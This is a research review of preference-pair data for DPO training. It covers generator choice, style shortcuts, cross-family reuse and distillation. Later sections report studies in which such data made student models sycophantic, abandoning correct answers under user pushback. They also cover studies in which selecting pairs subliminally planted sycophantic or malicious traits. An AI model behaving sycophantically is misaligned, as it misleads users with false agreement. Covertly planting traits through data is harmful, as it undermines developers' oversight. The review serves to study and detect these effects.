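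| Chosen generator | Its own mathematics average | Gap in step coherence |
|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 51.4 | 0.96 |
| s1-14B | 61.7 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-4B | 70.5 | 1.77 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student itself) | 71.1 | 2.01 |
| s1-32B | 72.5 | 2.00 |
| Nemotron-49B | 74.0 | 2.08 |

All the training problems were mathematical, but only the student's science and programming scores kept rising with stronger generators. Lee and colleagues think the student was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve. Its starting score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was only 12.1%.

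They credit the wider gap for the gains in science and programming. But the rejected answers never changed, so the gap and the quality of the chosen answers rose together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In the last three rows, the gap in step coherence barely changed between Nemotron-8B and Nemotron-49B, while the generators' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 57.7 to 77.0. If the student kept improving over that range, better chosen answers are at least as likely a cause as the wider gap.

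#### Right and wrong answers

Most developers who build preference pairs for mathematics choose a correct solution and reject an incorrect one. Lee and colleagues tested how much that matters. They used Nemotron-4B, which is almost as good as the student, to write both answers in each pair for 3,500 problems. They then trained the student on four versions of the data: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct.

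All four pairings raised the mathematics average above the starting 71.1%. Training the student to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best, at 73.0%, and training it to prefer some wrong answers to others worked worst, at 71.9%. Even the student trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones improved. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student learns mostly about the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

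That conclusion needs a control the team didn't run. Both answers came from the same model, so in the right-over-right and wrong-over-wrong data there is no obvious reason for the chosen answer to be better than the rejected one. The gains may instead come from how the team selected checkpoints. It trained each student until the loss settled, then kept the best-performing checkpoint from just before that point. If it judged checkpoints by the same benchmarks it used to measure the gains, even useless training would tend to show a small improvement. Training on randomly labeled pairs would show how much of the 0.8 to 1.9 point gain comes from checkpoint selection.

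The science scores are closer to what the labels would suggest. The student started at about 56.65% on the two science benchmarks combined. It reached 57.26% when trained to prefer right answers over wrong ones and 57.09% when both answers were wrong, but stayed at 56.72% and 56.63% when the rejected answers were right. Learning to reject wrong answers may therefore carry over to other subjects better than learning to imitate right ones, although differences this small could easily be chance.

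Geng and colleagues' student did get worse when they reversed its labels, but that reversal marked the weaker model's answers as chosen. Together, the two experiments suggest that which model wrote the chosen answer matters more than whether its final number is correct. This would also explain how the size rule can work on mathematics problems despite choosing many wrong answers.

#### Five thousand pairs instead of 16,500

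If some pairs have a much larger sample-level gap than others, a developer might train only on those. Lee and colleagues took the 16,500 pairs in which s1-32B's response is preferred to s1-3B's and ranked them by the gap in each of the five qualities. They then trained on the top 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

On the four harder mathematics benchmarks, training on the full dataset raised the student's score from about 56.4% to 60%. Every set of 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that 60%, and the best set of 1,000 raised the starting score by 2.3 points. Ranking by step coherence gave the most consistent results, but its selection of 1,000 pairs overlapped by 87% with the one based on the overall plan.

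Training on the 5,000 selected pairs does save time, but the experiment didn't compare them with 5,000 random pairs. Hugging Face found that a few thousand unselected pairs could do nearly as well as hundreds of thousands. Choosing pairs by their quality gap may help, or any 5,000 pairs may be enough. The grading also depends on a 120B judge, which offsets some of the savings from generating data with small models.

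## When a fixed pair of generators misleads the student

When the size rule is applied to a single pair of generators, any habit that distinguishes the two models, such as writing in bullet points, also distinguishes chosen from rejected answers. A student can lower its DPO loss by picking up or dropping that habit without improving its answers. In October 2026, Curci and colleagues argued that this makes a single pair a poor source of preference data.

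### Single pairs against many judged generators

They started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a language model had judged answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two models from one family, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They tried five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

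After SFT, OLMo 2 1B averaged 38.75 on four benchmarks. The original preference data raised that average by 4.80 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Even the best single pair, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, raised it by 0.67 points.

The team tested the six other students, all released chat models, on seven benchmarks. Four students trained on each of the five pairs in turn, and the other two trained only on the pair Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. The table shows how their average scores changed, in points. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment with nine generators and no judge.

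| Student | Before training | Many generators with a judge | Single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 (one pair) | – |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 (one pair) | – |

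The judged data did better for every student, though only narrowly for Mistral 7B, where two of the five single pairs matched or beat it. More than half of the lead comes from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Across the four students trained on all five pairs, the judged data raised IFEval scores by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the single pairs. On the other six benchmarks, the judged data led by about 1.1 points. Similarly, Olmo 3's developers found that pairs from two Qwen3 models lowered IFEval scores and that adding judged pairs restored them.

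Poor tuning may explain some of the weakest single-pair results. The highest learning rate in the search often damaged students trained on single pairs. The team added lower rates to the search only after its first experiments, including those with Qwen3 4B over 0.6B.

### How a style becomes a shortcut

Curci and colleagues derive a simple formula for how well a style predicts the label. Suppose the chosen generator uses bold text in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected generator in a share $p_r$. Someone who can see only the bold text guesses that the answer with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both answers have it or neither does. If the generators write independently, the guess is right with probability

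$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen answer has bold text, and the second covers pairs decided by a coin toss. If the rejected generator uses bold text more often, guessing the answer without bold text works equally well, so only the size of the difference between the two generators' rates matters.

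If 70% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers have bold text, only the chosen answer has it in 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both answers have bold text or neither does. Guessing that the answer with bold text was chosen, and tossing a coin when the two tie, is therefore right 75% of the time (56% plus half of 38%), although it uses no information about quality. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because they have the same difference in style.

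A check on the whole dataset can miss a shortcut that depends on the prompt. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems, where the chosen generator uses bold text in 70% of its answers and the rejected one in 20%. The other half are ordinary chat, where the shares are reversed. Each generator then uses bold text in 45% of its answers overall, and the formula gives 50%, no better than guessing. But the student also reads the prompt, so it can learn to favor bold text in mathematics and avoid it in chat, a shortcut that is right 75% of the time in both.

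Real generators also differ in many ways at once. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only eleven formatting features, such as boxed results and bullet points, to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. It scored 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for a second pair, picked as an extreme case, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

Length is another giveaway. The chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias, and they did help the four chat models more than the Qwen3 pairs did, by 0.70 points against 0.07 on average. But the Gemma pairs, with the strongest length bias of all, brought 0.52 points, so length can't be the main explanation. (The version of DPO in these experiments also corrects for length.)

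Students trained on single pairs did learn to tell the answers apart. The share of pairs in which training had favored the chosen answer was about 27 percentage points higher than with the original data, yet benchmark scores lagged behind. Curci and colleagues read this as a sign that the students were exploiting shortcuts. This interpretation depends on both kinds of data having the same quality gap, but replacing the answers changed the gap too. A wider quality gap would also make a 32B model's answers easier to separate from a 0.6B model's. The team did not test the interpretation directly by removing the style differences and retraining.

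### What more generators can and can't fix

Instead, they increased the number of generators. If the pairs come from many models, the formula still holds with the average difference in place of $p_c-p_r$. Suppose the chosen generator uses bold text 50 percentage points more often than the rejected one in half of the pairs, and 30 points less often in the other half. The average difference is then 10 points, so choosing the response with bold text is right only 55% of the time.

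For the follow-up, the team sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always preferred the answer from the higher tier. Models in the middle tier wrote the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so their habits predicted the label poorly. Three of the four students gained more than they had from single generator pairs. On average, using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single generator pairs and the judged data.

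The students may have learned more simply because many pairs in the pool had a wider gap in instruction following, rather than because the generators were more diverse. Most of the improvement was again on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B went from no gain to a gain of 9.1 points. On that benchmark, generators in the top tier score 71% to 77% and those in the bottom tier 16% to 47%, so many pairs in the pool differ far more than Gemma 2 27B and 9B, which score 77% and 73%.

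Mixing generators also leaves some shortcuts in place. If better models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models contribute, even when a judge picks the better answer. Generators also have to be mixed within each kind of prompt, because if one pair of models writes all the mathematics answers and another writes all the chat answers, each kind of prompt still has a fixed pair.

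### Why the earlier experiments succeeded

The formula applies to any fixed pair, including the Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B models that Geng and colleagues used to match the results of training on a judged dataset. Lee and colleagues also improved a reasoning model with one fixed pair of weaker generators. A style shortcut in the data is therefore not enough to make training fail.

One difference is the strength of the students. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, none of Curci and colleagues' seven students started above 60.5%. Gemma 2 27B scored 80.7%, and even two of the rejected generators beat every student, Gemma 2 9B with 79.5% and OLMo 2 1B Instruct with 67.5%. In mathematics, these pairs pushed students away from answers that were typically better than their own. The two Gemma models are also almost equally good at mathematics, so students can learn little from the contrast between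 them. Both datasets that harmed Geng and colleagues' student also came from two generators much stronger than the student.

This doesn't hold for every skill or every pair. OLMo 2 1B Instruct is weak at programming, scoring 22.6% on the benchmark MBPP, where the six chat models started at 39% or more. Curci and colleagues give no comparable scores for the Qwen3 generators. But the students were generally weaker than the models that wrote the chosen answers, so the study tests the size rule in ordinary strong-to-weak training and provides little evidence about whether weak pairs can improve a stronger model.

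The conflict with *Olmo 3* is harder to explain because its chosen generator was also stronger than the student. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised the 7B Instruct model's average score by 5.7 points. Pairs from the same two generators changed the scores of Curci and colleagues' students by −0.14 to +0.67 points. The Olmo 3 student was larger than most of these students and trained on different prompts. It had also not yet had preference training, but neither had OLMo 2 1B, which gained only 0.67 points. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered.

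A fairer test of weak data would use a student that beats both generators, and train it once on data from a single pair and once on data from a pool with the same quality gap. The success with the 3B and 1.5B models stands, but until someone runs this test, it is risky to assume that any two models of different sizes will do as well.

### A habit that the answers don't show

Developers can see and count bold text, but a fixed pair of generators can also change how a student behaves in situations that rarely occur in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues studied how readily models abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

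The study uses 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly. After the model answers, the user objects in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook proves the model wrong. The sycophancy rate is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer.

For the 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct, this rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. About half of the DPO data were the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, and most of the rest were the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each half separately. The rate rose to 21.1% with the judged pairs and to 38.1% with the Qwen3 pairs. (The paper's text gives 35% for the latter, and its detailed table 38.1%.)

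They then had other models answer the prompts from the Qwen3 half and trained the same student on 15 combinations of generators. These are some of the results:

| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own sycophancy rates (%) | Student's rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 and 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 and 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6 and 5.3 | 15.8 |
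| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 and 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3 and 24.2 | 21.9 |

Qwen3 32B was hardly more sycophantic than the student was before training, yet training the student to prefer its answers to the 0.6B model's tripled the student's rate of sycophancy. The student became more sycophantic than either generator, much as Geng and colleagues' student came to use more bold headings than either of its generators. DPO can make a student exceed its generators in bad habits as well as good ones.

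DPO responds to how much more likely an answer is from one generator than from the other, so Blank and colleagues compared the student's sycophancy rate with the logarithm of the ratio of the generators' rates. For Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, this logarithm is $\ln(13.6/0.6)\approx3.1$. Across the 15 combinations, it accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

The OLMo 2 models help separate the effect of the chosen generator's sycophancy from the effect of its size. Larger models are often more sycophantic, but in this pair the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring the smaller model's answers raised the student's sycophancy rate, while preferring the larger model's answers left it about the same.

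The Llama 3.2 pair comes closest to training on weak data. Its chosen generator scored 58.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the student scored 56.3%. The two Llama models are almost equally sycophantic, but the student's sycophancy rate still rose from 12.5% to 21.9%, so the ratio doesn't fully explain the increase.

Swapping the labels does not solve the problem. The student that preferred Qwen3 0.6B's answers almost never gave in, but its MMLU score fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that fall is an artifact, because a fifth of its replies reached the length limit without naming an option. The student also did not become firm in general, since it gave in 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option, a kind of objection that the main measure leaves out.

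#### Why filtering didn't work

The training data contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. A judge model classified 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one answer endorsed a false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so the labels, if anything, discouraged open agreement with mistakes.

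Blank and colleagues also tried to find and remove the responsible pairs. They compared the change in the model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two answers in each pair. Removing the 60,000 pairs that matched best did not lower the student's sycophancy.

Training on random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs suggests why. The student's rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000, 31.1% with 75,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A developer who removed a few thousand suspicious pairs would still have enough left to produce the effect. As in Olmo 3's own tests, more pairs also meant longer training, so either could have caused the higher rate.

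Learning from comparisons between answers seems to strengthen the effect. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers produced rates of 32% to 45%. One of them was APO-zero, the loss that Hugging Face chose for SmolLM3.

The result also held for Tülu 3 8B. Training on its original judged data lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while training on answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger students are more or less susceptible.

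### Subliminal learning and hidden signals in preference data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, the training data has even less visible connection to what the student learns. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A model instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards anything that isn't a number. A student built from the same base model then trains on the lists, without the instruction, and often comes to favor owls.

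Cloud and colleagues held that this requires a shared base model. Later researchers found some transfer between different models, but it tends to be weaker. In one variant that used ordinary text instead of numbers, readers could often find faint traces of the preference in the data. In the sycophancy result, most of the generators had different base models from the students, and nobody had removed the meaning from the answers, so the two effects may have different causes.

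Labels alone can carry such a preference too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, marked which lists were better. DPO on these labels made the student favour the animal more, and DPO on swapped labels made it favour the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.

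In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) replaced the labels with a judge's scores and used students of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 settings, and the shifts were small. They detected none when the judge came from a different model family. Using a small annotator from another family may therefore carry a lower risk of this effect, although failing to detect it in students this small doesn't rule it out.

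#### Ordinary pairs, selected by a 1B model

Hidden effects don't need a biased generator or annotator. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced them just by selecting pairs from existing preference data. They give a model an instruction $s$, such as to reply in Spanish, and compute for each pair how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the chosen answer:

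$$w=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the selecting model's probability for an answer, with or without the instruction. For most pairs, $w$ is close to zero and reflects nothing a reader would notice. But when a student trains on thousands of pairs with slightly positive values, each pair pushes it a little in the same direction. In one experiment, a student began to reply in Spanish although the preference data contained no Spanish.

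A weak model can change the character of a stronger one, even one from a different model family, just by filtering preference data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction to be malicious. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in all five students, including 7B and 8B models from other families. Random pairs from the same data had less effect.

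The selection here was deliberate, but a filter with an unintended bias could in principle have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues offer a partial defense. Their method searches for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset's preferences, which can reveal a hidden trait before anyone trains on the data. For almost all the students, at least one of three searches found a prompt that revealed the trait, while searches on random pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

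Training with a higher $\beta$, which holds the student closer to the frozen copy, is not a reliable defense against a hidden preference in the selected pairs. Feng and colleagues found that students picked up the preference more strongly when $\beta$ was higher, and found no transfer when it was low.

### Unwanted changes behind better scores

Training on the Qwen3 pairs raised the Olmo 3 student's MMLU score from 56.3% to 57.7% while its sycophancy rate tripled. For Tülu 3 8B, answers from the same two generators raised MMLU from 57.6% to 58.5% and more than doubled sycophancy. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have kept both datasets.

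Blank and colleagues suggest using chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Developers can easily check this before training, and could do the same for other known traits, such as resistance to jailbreaks. But the two Llama models passed this check, and training on their answers still made the student more sycophantic, so developers also need to test the student after training.

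## Preference pairs reused across model families

Many of the students discussed so far learned from another company's models. Answers from Qwen models improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which descends from Llama, and OLMo-2-7B-SFT, so preference pairs can work across families, though the difference in family could still make them less effective. If another model's answers help a student less than its own would, the reason may be that the other model comes from a different family and writes in a way the student wouldn't. The other model may also be weaker, or the student may have changed since the answers were collected. Most experiments vary at least two of these factors at once.

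### Answers the student would rarely write

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate how often a model reaches a given partial answer from what it writes next. Another model's answers can train the student to continue from partial answers it seldom reaches on its own.

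Suppose a student model uses an equation for 98% of word problems and a table for the other 2%. It is trained on preference pairs from a model that always uses a table. Both answers in each pair start with the same table, but the rejected one then makes a mistake. Training cuts the student's error rate on table solutions from 30% to 10%. If the improvement applies only to tables, the student's overall error rate falls by $0.02\times20=0.4$ percentage points. The same improvement on equation solutions would have lowered it by 19.6 points.

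The pairs don't directly teach the student to draw more tables, either. Both answers start with the same tokens, which contribute equally to $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ and so cancel in the DPO loss. SFT on the chosen answer, however, would make tables more common.

The loss of signal is usually smaller in practice than in this example, because a student that learns to add up a table correctly may also get better at equations. Zhao and colleagues point out that other models' answers can also show the student approaches it would not reliably find by itself.

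By 2024, some studies had found that training on the student's own answers was important, while others got good results without it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on toy problems and full language models. Methods generally did better if they used the student's own answers or actively pushed down the probability of bad ones. Both features help a model shift probability quickly towards good answers. DPO on another model's pairs has only the second feature, so one would expect it to do better than SFT on the same answers but worse than DPO on the student's own.

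### A 9B student and a 3B generator

The results in *CroCo* follow that order. The study took 20,000 English prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, and a reward model scored them. Each pair used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. EuroLLM then trained on these pairs, either in one language at a time or in all seven together, for a total of 14 settings. The tests covered reading comprehension, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, grammatical acceptability and the meaning of words in context.

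The researchers repeated all this with answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model from another developer. The table shows the average change in EuroLLM's score over the 14 settings, calculated from the study's results by language:

| Training method | EuroLLM's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring answers | −0.43 | −5.71 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.55 | +0.14 |

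SFT on the original dataset's answers also did badly, losing 4.7 points on average. Switching from EuroLLM's answers to aya-3B's lowered scores by more than five points with SFT but only 0.4 with DPO. The source of the answers therefore mattered far more for SFT, which trains a model to imitate them, than for DPO, which trains it on comparisons between them.

With DPO, aya-3B's preference pairs improved EuroLLM's score in 8 of the 14 settings, while pairs made from EuroLLM's own answers improved it in 10. The largest gain from aya-3B's pairs was 1.7 points on the Danish tests, more than EuroLLM gained there from its own pairs. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the seven Danish tests, on word meanings, where the score rose from 45 to 56.

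The experiment can't establish the study's claim that the origin of the answers caused the shortfall, because aya-3B is both from another family and weaker. It also generated its answers at a sampling temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. A lower temperature makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, so the chosen and rejected answers probably differed less.

The same pairs also changed aya-3B's average score on these tests by at most 0.6 points in any language, although aya-3B had written every answer in them. The pairs may therefore have been poor training data for this kind of test, whichever model was trained on them. They did seem to improve aya-3B's chat answers, according to one of two judge models, but the study reports no chat test for EuroLLM trained on them.

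### Whose answers are better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran a broader comparison. They used UltraFeedback's prompts throughout and had the same small model, PairRM, label all the pairs. Each student trained once on UltraFeedback's answers and once on its own. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Student | Before | UltraFeedback's answers | Own answers | How often its own answers beat UltraFeedback's |
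|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B (after SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Only Llama 3 did better when trained on its own answers than on the dataset's, and it was also the only student whose answers PairRM usually ranked higher. (The paper's formula for the last column gives the opposite share, but its conclusions only make sense this way round.) Sun, Li and colleagues suggest making this comparison before training and using whichever answers rank higher. The comparison takes little compute, and it picked the better answers for all five students at the start. It failed for Zephyr after the model had trained for a round on its own answers. PairRM then ranked Zephyr's answers higher 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback's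 still added 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for Zephyr's own.

These results suggest that training on other models' answers often works less well than training on the student's own because the other models' answers are worse. Huang and Goyal's results are consistent with this, since only the larger of their two students did better with its own answers. A strong student also soon stopped gaining much from the old answers. After one round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the same dataset added 0.1 points to Llama 3's score, while a round on its own answers added 12.8.

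#### Changing only the family

To find out which property of other models' answers matters, Sun, Li and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. At first, these pairs added 5.4 points, about the same as the 5.6 from Zephyr's own answers, although Llama 3 was far stronger. UltraFeedback's answers added 12.7 points. They were lower in quality than Llama 3's but more varied, and the researchers conclude that a student at an early stage needs variety most. However, the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different models, so they may also differ more from each other in quality, which could explain part of the gain.

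After training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr scored 20.8 on AlpacaEval with length correction, and Llama 3 scored 24.6. From there, training on Llama 3's answers raised Zephyr's score by 8.6 points, while training on its own answers instead raised it by 12.5. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of model family, because the prompts, annotator and student were the same and the two generators were similar in strength. Without the length correction, the two versions of Zephyr won almost the same share of comparisons (37.0% and 36.9%), so any penalty for using another family's answers may have had more to do with length than with quality.

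*When Data is the Algorithm* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same preference pairs, after giving both the same SFT. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains answers from several Llama models and none from Qwen, so a family advantage should have favored Llama. But the Llama student gained 1.3 points on average over 14 benchmarks, and the Qwen student gained 1.8. With Tülu 3's preference data, Llama gained 3.9 points and Qwen gained 3.0. Neither result suggests that a student needs answers from its own family.

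(For generator strength, the cleanest test is still Geng and colleagues' 21 pairs of Qwen models, which varied strength within one family.)

### Qwen's answers for Llama and Gemma

If a difference in family does weaken the signal, a better loss might correct for it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that DPO in effect treats every pair as if the student had written it. Their method, RePO, takes into account how likely each answer was under the model that did write it. Leaving out the step-by-step details, it scores an answer as

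$$s(y)=\alpha\left[g(y)+\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $g(y)$ is the same shift in log-probability as in DPO, $\mu$ is the generator, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(s(y_w)-s(y_l))$. The added term is low when the student finds an answer much less likely than its generator did.

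In an example with $\alpha=1$, the generator gives every token a probability of 0.8, and the student gives the chosen answer's tokens 0.4 and the rejected answer's tokens 0.2. Before any training, the two scores are $\ln 0.5\approx-0.69$ and $\ln 0.25\approx-1.39$, so the chosen answer already scores higher. The loss pushes on the difference in scores with a strength of $1-\sigma(0.69)\approx0.33$. If the student's two probabilities were swapped, the strength would be 0.67. DPO would start at the same strength for both pairs. The correction therefore pushes less against bad answers that the student was unlikely to write anyway.

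For their mathematics experiments, Kim, Cho and colleagues had the specialist model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answer each training question eight times. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones, producing about 63,000 pairs. Because one model wrote both answers, the pairs don't contain the style differences that come from using two models. Huang and Goyal point out that developers can reuse such datasets to train other models.

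Different families split text into different tokens, which makes $\mu$ hard to calculate for a student from another family. For those students, the researchers used a simpler version that sets $\mu$ to 1, so the added term is just the student's average log-probability per token. These are some of the results, in percent of problems solved:

| Student | Test | Before | DPO | Simplified RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
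| Llama 3.1 8B Base | GSM8K | 20.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | MATH | 10.1 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 82.0 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 42.2 | 34.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | GSM8K | 78.8 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | MATH | 61.2 | 56.7 | 65.7 |

The pairs clearly improved the Llama base model, although some of the gain may reflect learning how to set out an answer. Plain DPO made the finished Llama chat model worse on both tests. DPO also lowered the MATH score of Qwen3 4B, which comes from the same family as the generator, so a mismatch between families may not explain the chat model's decline.

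The simplified correction also matched or beat DPO on most of five mathematics benchmarks for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five random seeds. However, the researchers tuned only their own method for these experiments and trained it with a learning rate ten times that of DPO. That difference could explain some of its lead. The results also provide little evidence about data from weaker models, because the generator was a mathematics specialist and very probably better at these problems than any of the students.

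### Old pairs and newer students

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, UltraFeedback's answers from 2023 improved all eight student models, which came from six families and ranged from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ran from 1.1 to 3.3 points and averaged 1.9, with no steady decline as size or starting score increased. In the OLMo 2 family, the 1B model gained 3.3 points and the 7B model 2.2, which is consistent with old pairs becoming less useful to better students. But SmolLM2 1.7B gained only 1.1 points, while the newer, stronger SmolLM3 3B gained 2.9.

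The study used the same training settings for every student, which may have suited some better than others. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tried nine combinations of settings on five sizes of Qwen3, with both UltraFeedback and Olmo 3's preference data. At 0.6B, the best settings for one dataset were also the best for the other, but at 1.7B the choice of dataset began to matter slightly. UltraFeedback worked best with the higher learning rates at every size. A student that seems to gain little from old pairs may therefore only need different settings.

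In an early result, by contrast, extra training on the same public preference data helped larger models more than smaller ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before the usual training on preference pairs, they added a stage that used votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, along with Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as vandalism. They then trained the models on just 500 or 5,000 pairs from other tasks, such as judging summaries and answering ethics questions.

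A bigger model can learn more from the same comparisons, at least when it only has to judge answers. This is evidence that a fixed dataset doesn't have to become less useful as models grow. It doesn't show what happens once a model writes better answers than the dataset contains, because people on Stack Exchange wrote these answers and the models of 2021 were hardly better writers than they were.

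A small experiment in *CroCo* comes closest to testing whether preference pairs go stale as a model trains. EuroLLM trained either on answers it had written beforehand or on new ones it wrote during training. The old answers raised its score on the Danish tests by about 0.6 points, while the new ones left it within 0.2 points of where it started. Perhaps the new answers didn't help because the model began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The version with new answers also had only 16 candidates per prompt to choose from, instead of 64, and *CroCo* presents the result as only suggestive.

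Sun, Li and colleagues, however, found that after one round of training on its own answers, Llama 3 gained another 10.5 points from training on new ones it wrote. They didn't try a second round on the old answers, so the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the fresh data.

Pan and colleagues describe a compromise for developers who already have preference data from other models. The model being trained generates one batch of answers before training starts or resumes, and the developer mixes the resulting pairs into the existing data. This requires far less judging than collecting new answers throughout training.

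## What distillation research adds

A preference pair gives the student model two finished answers and a label showing which was preferred. Distillation gives it much more information, because the student learns to match a teacher model's output, often including the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Developers mostly use distillation to make a small model imitate a large one. But the research also shows what happens when the teacher is the smaller model, and researchers have recently developed ways to transfer what a small model learned without making the student imitate it.

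### The capacity gap

The strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student. As the teacher gets larger, a student of fixed size first improves, then levels off and eventually gets worse. Researchers attribute this to the capacity gap between the two models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, credit Mirzadeh and colleagues with recognizing the problem in vision models in 2020.

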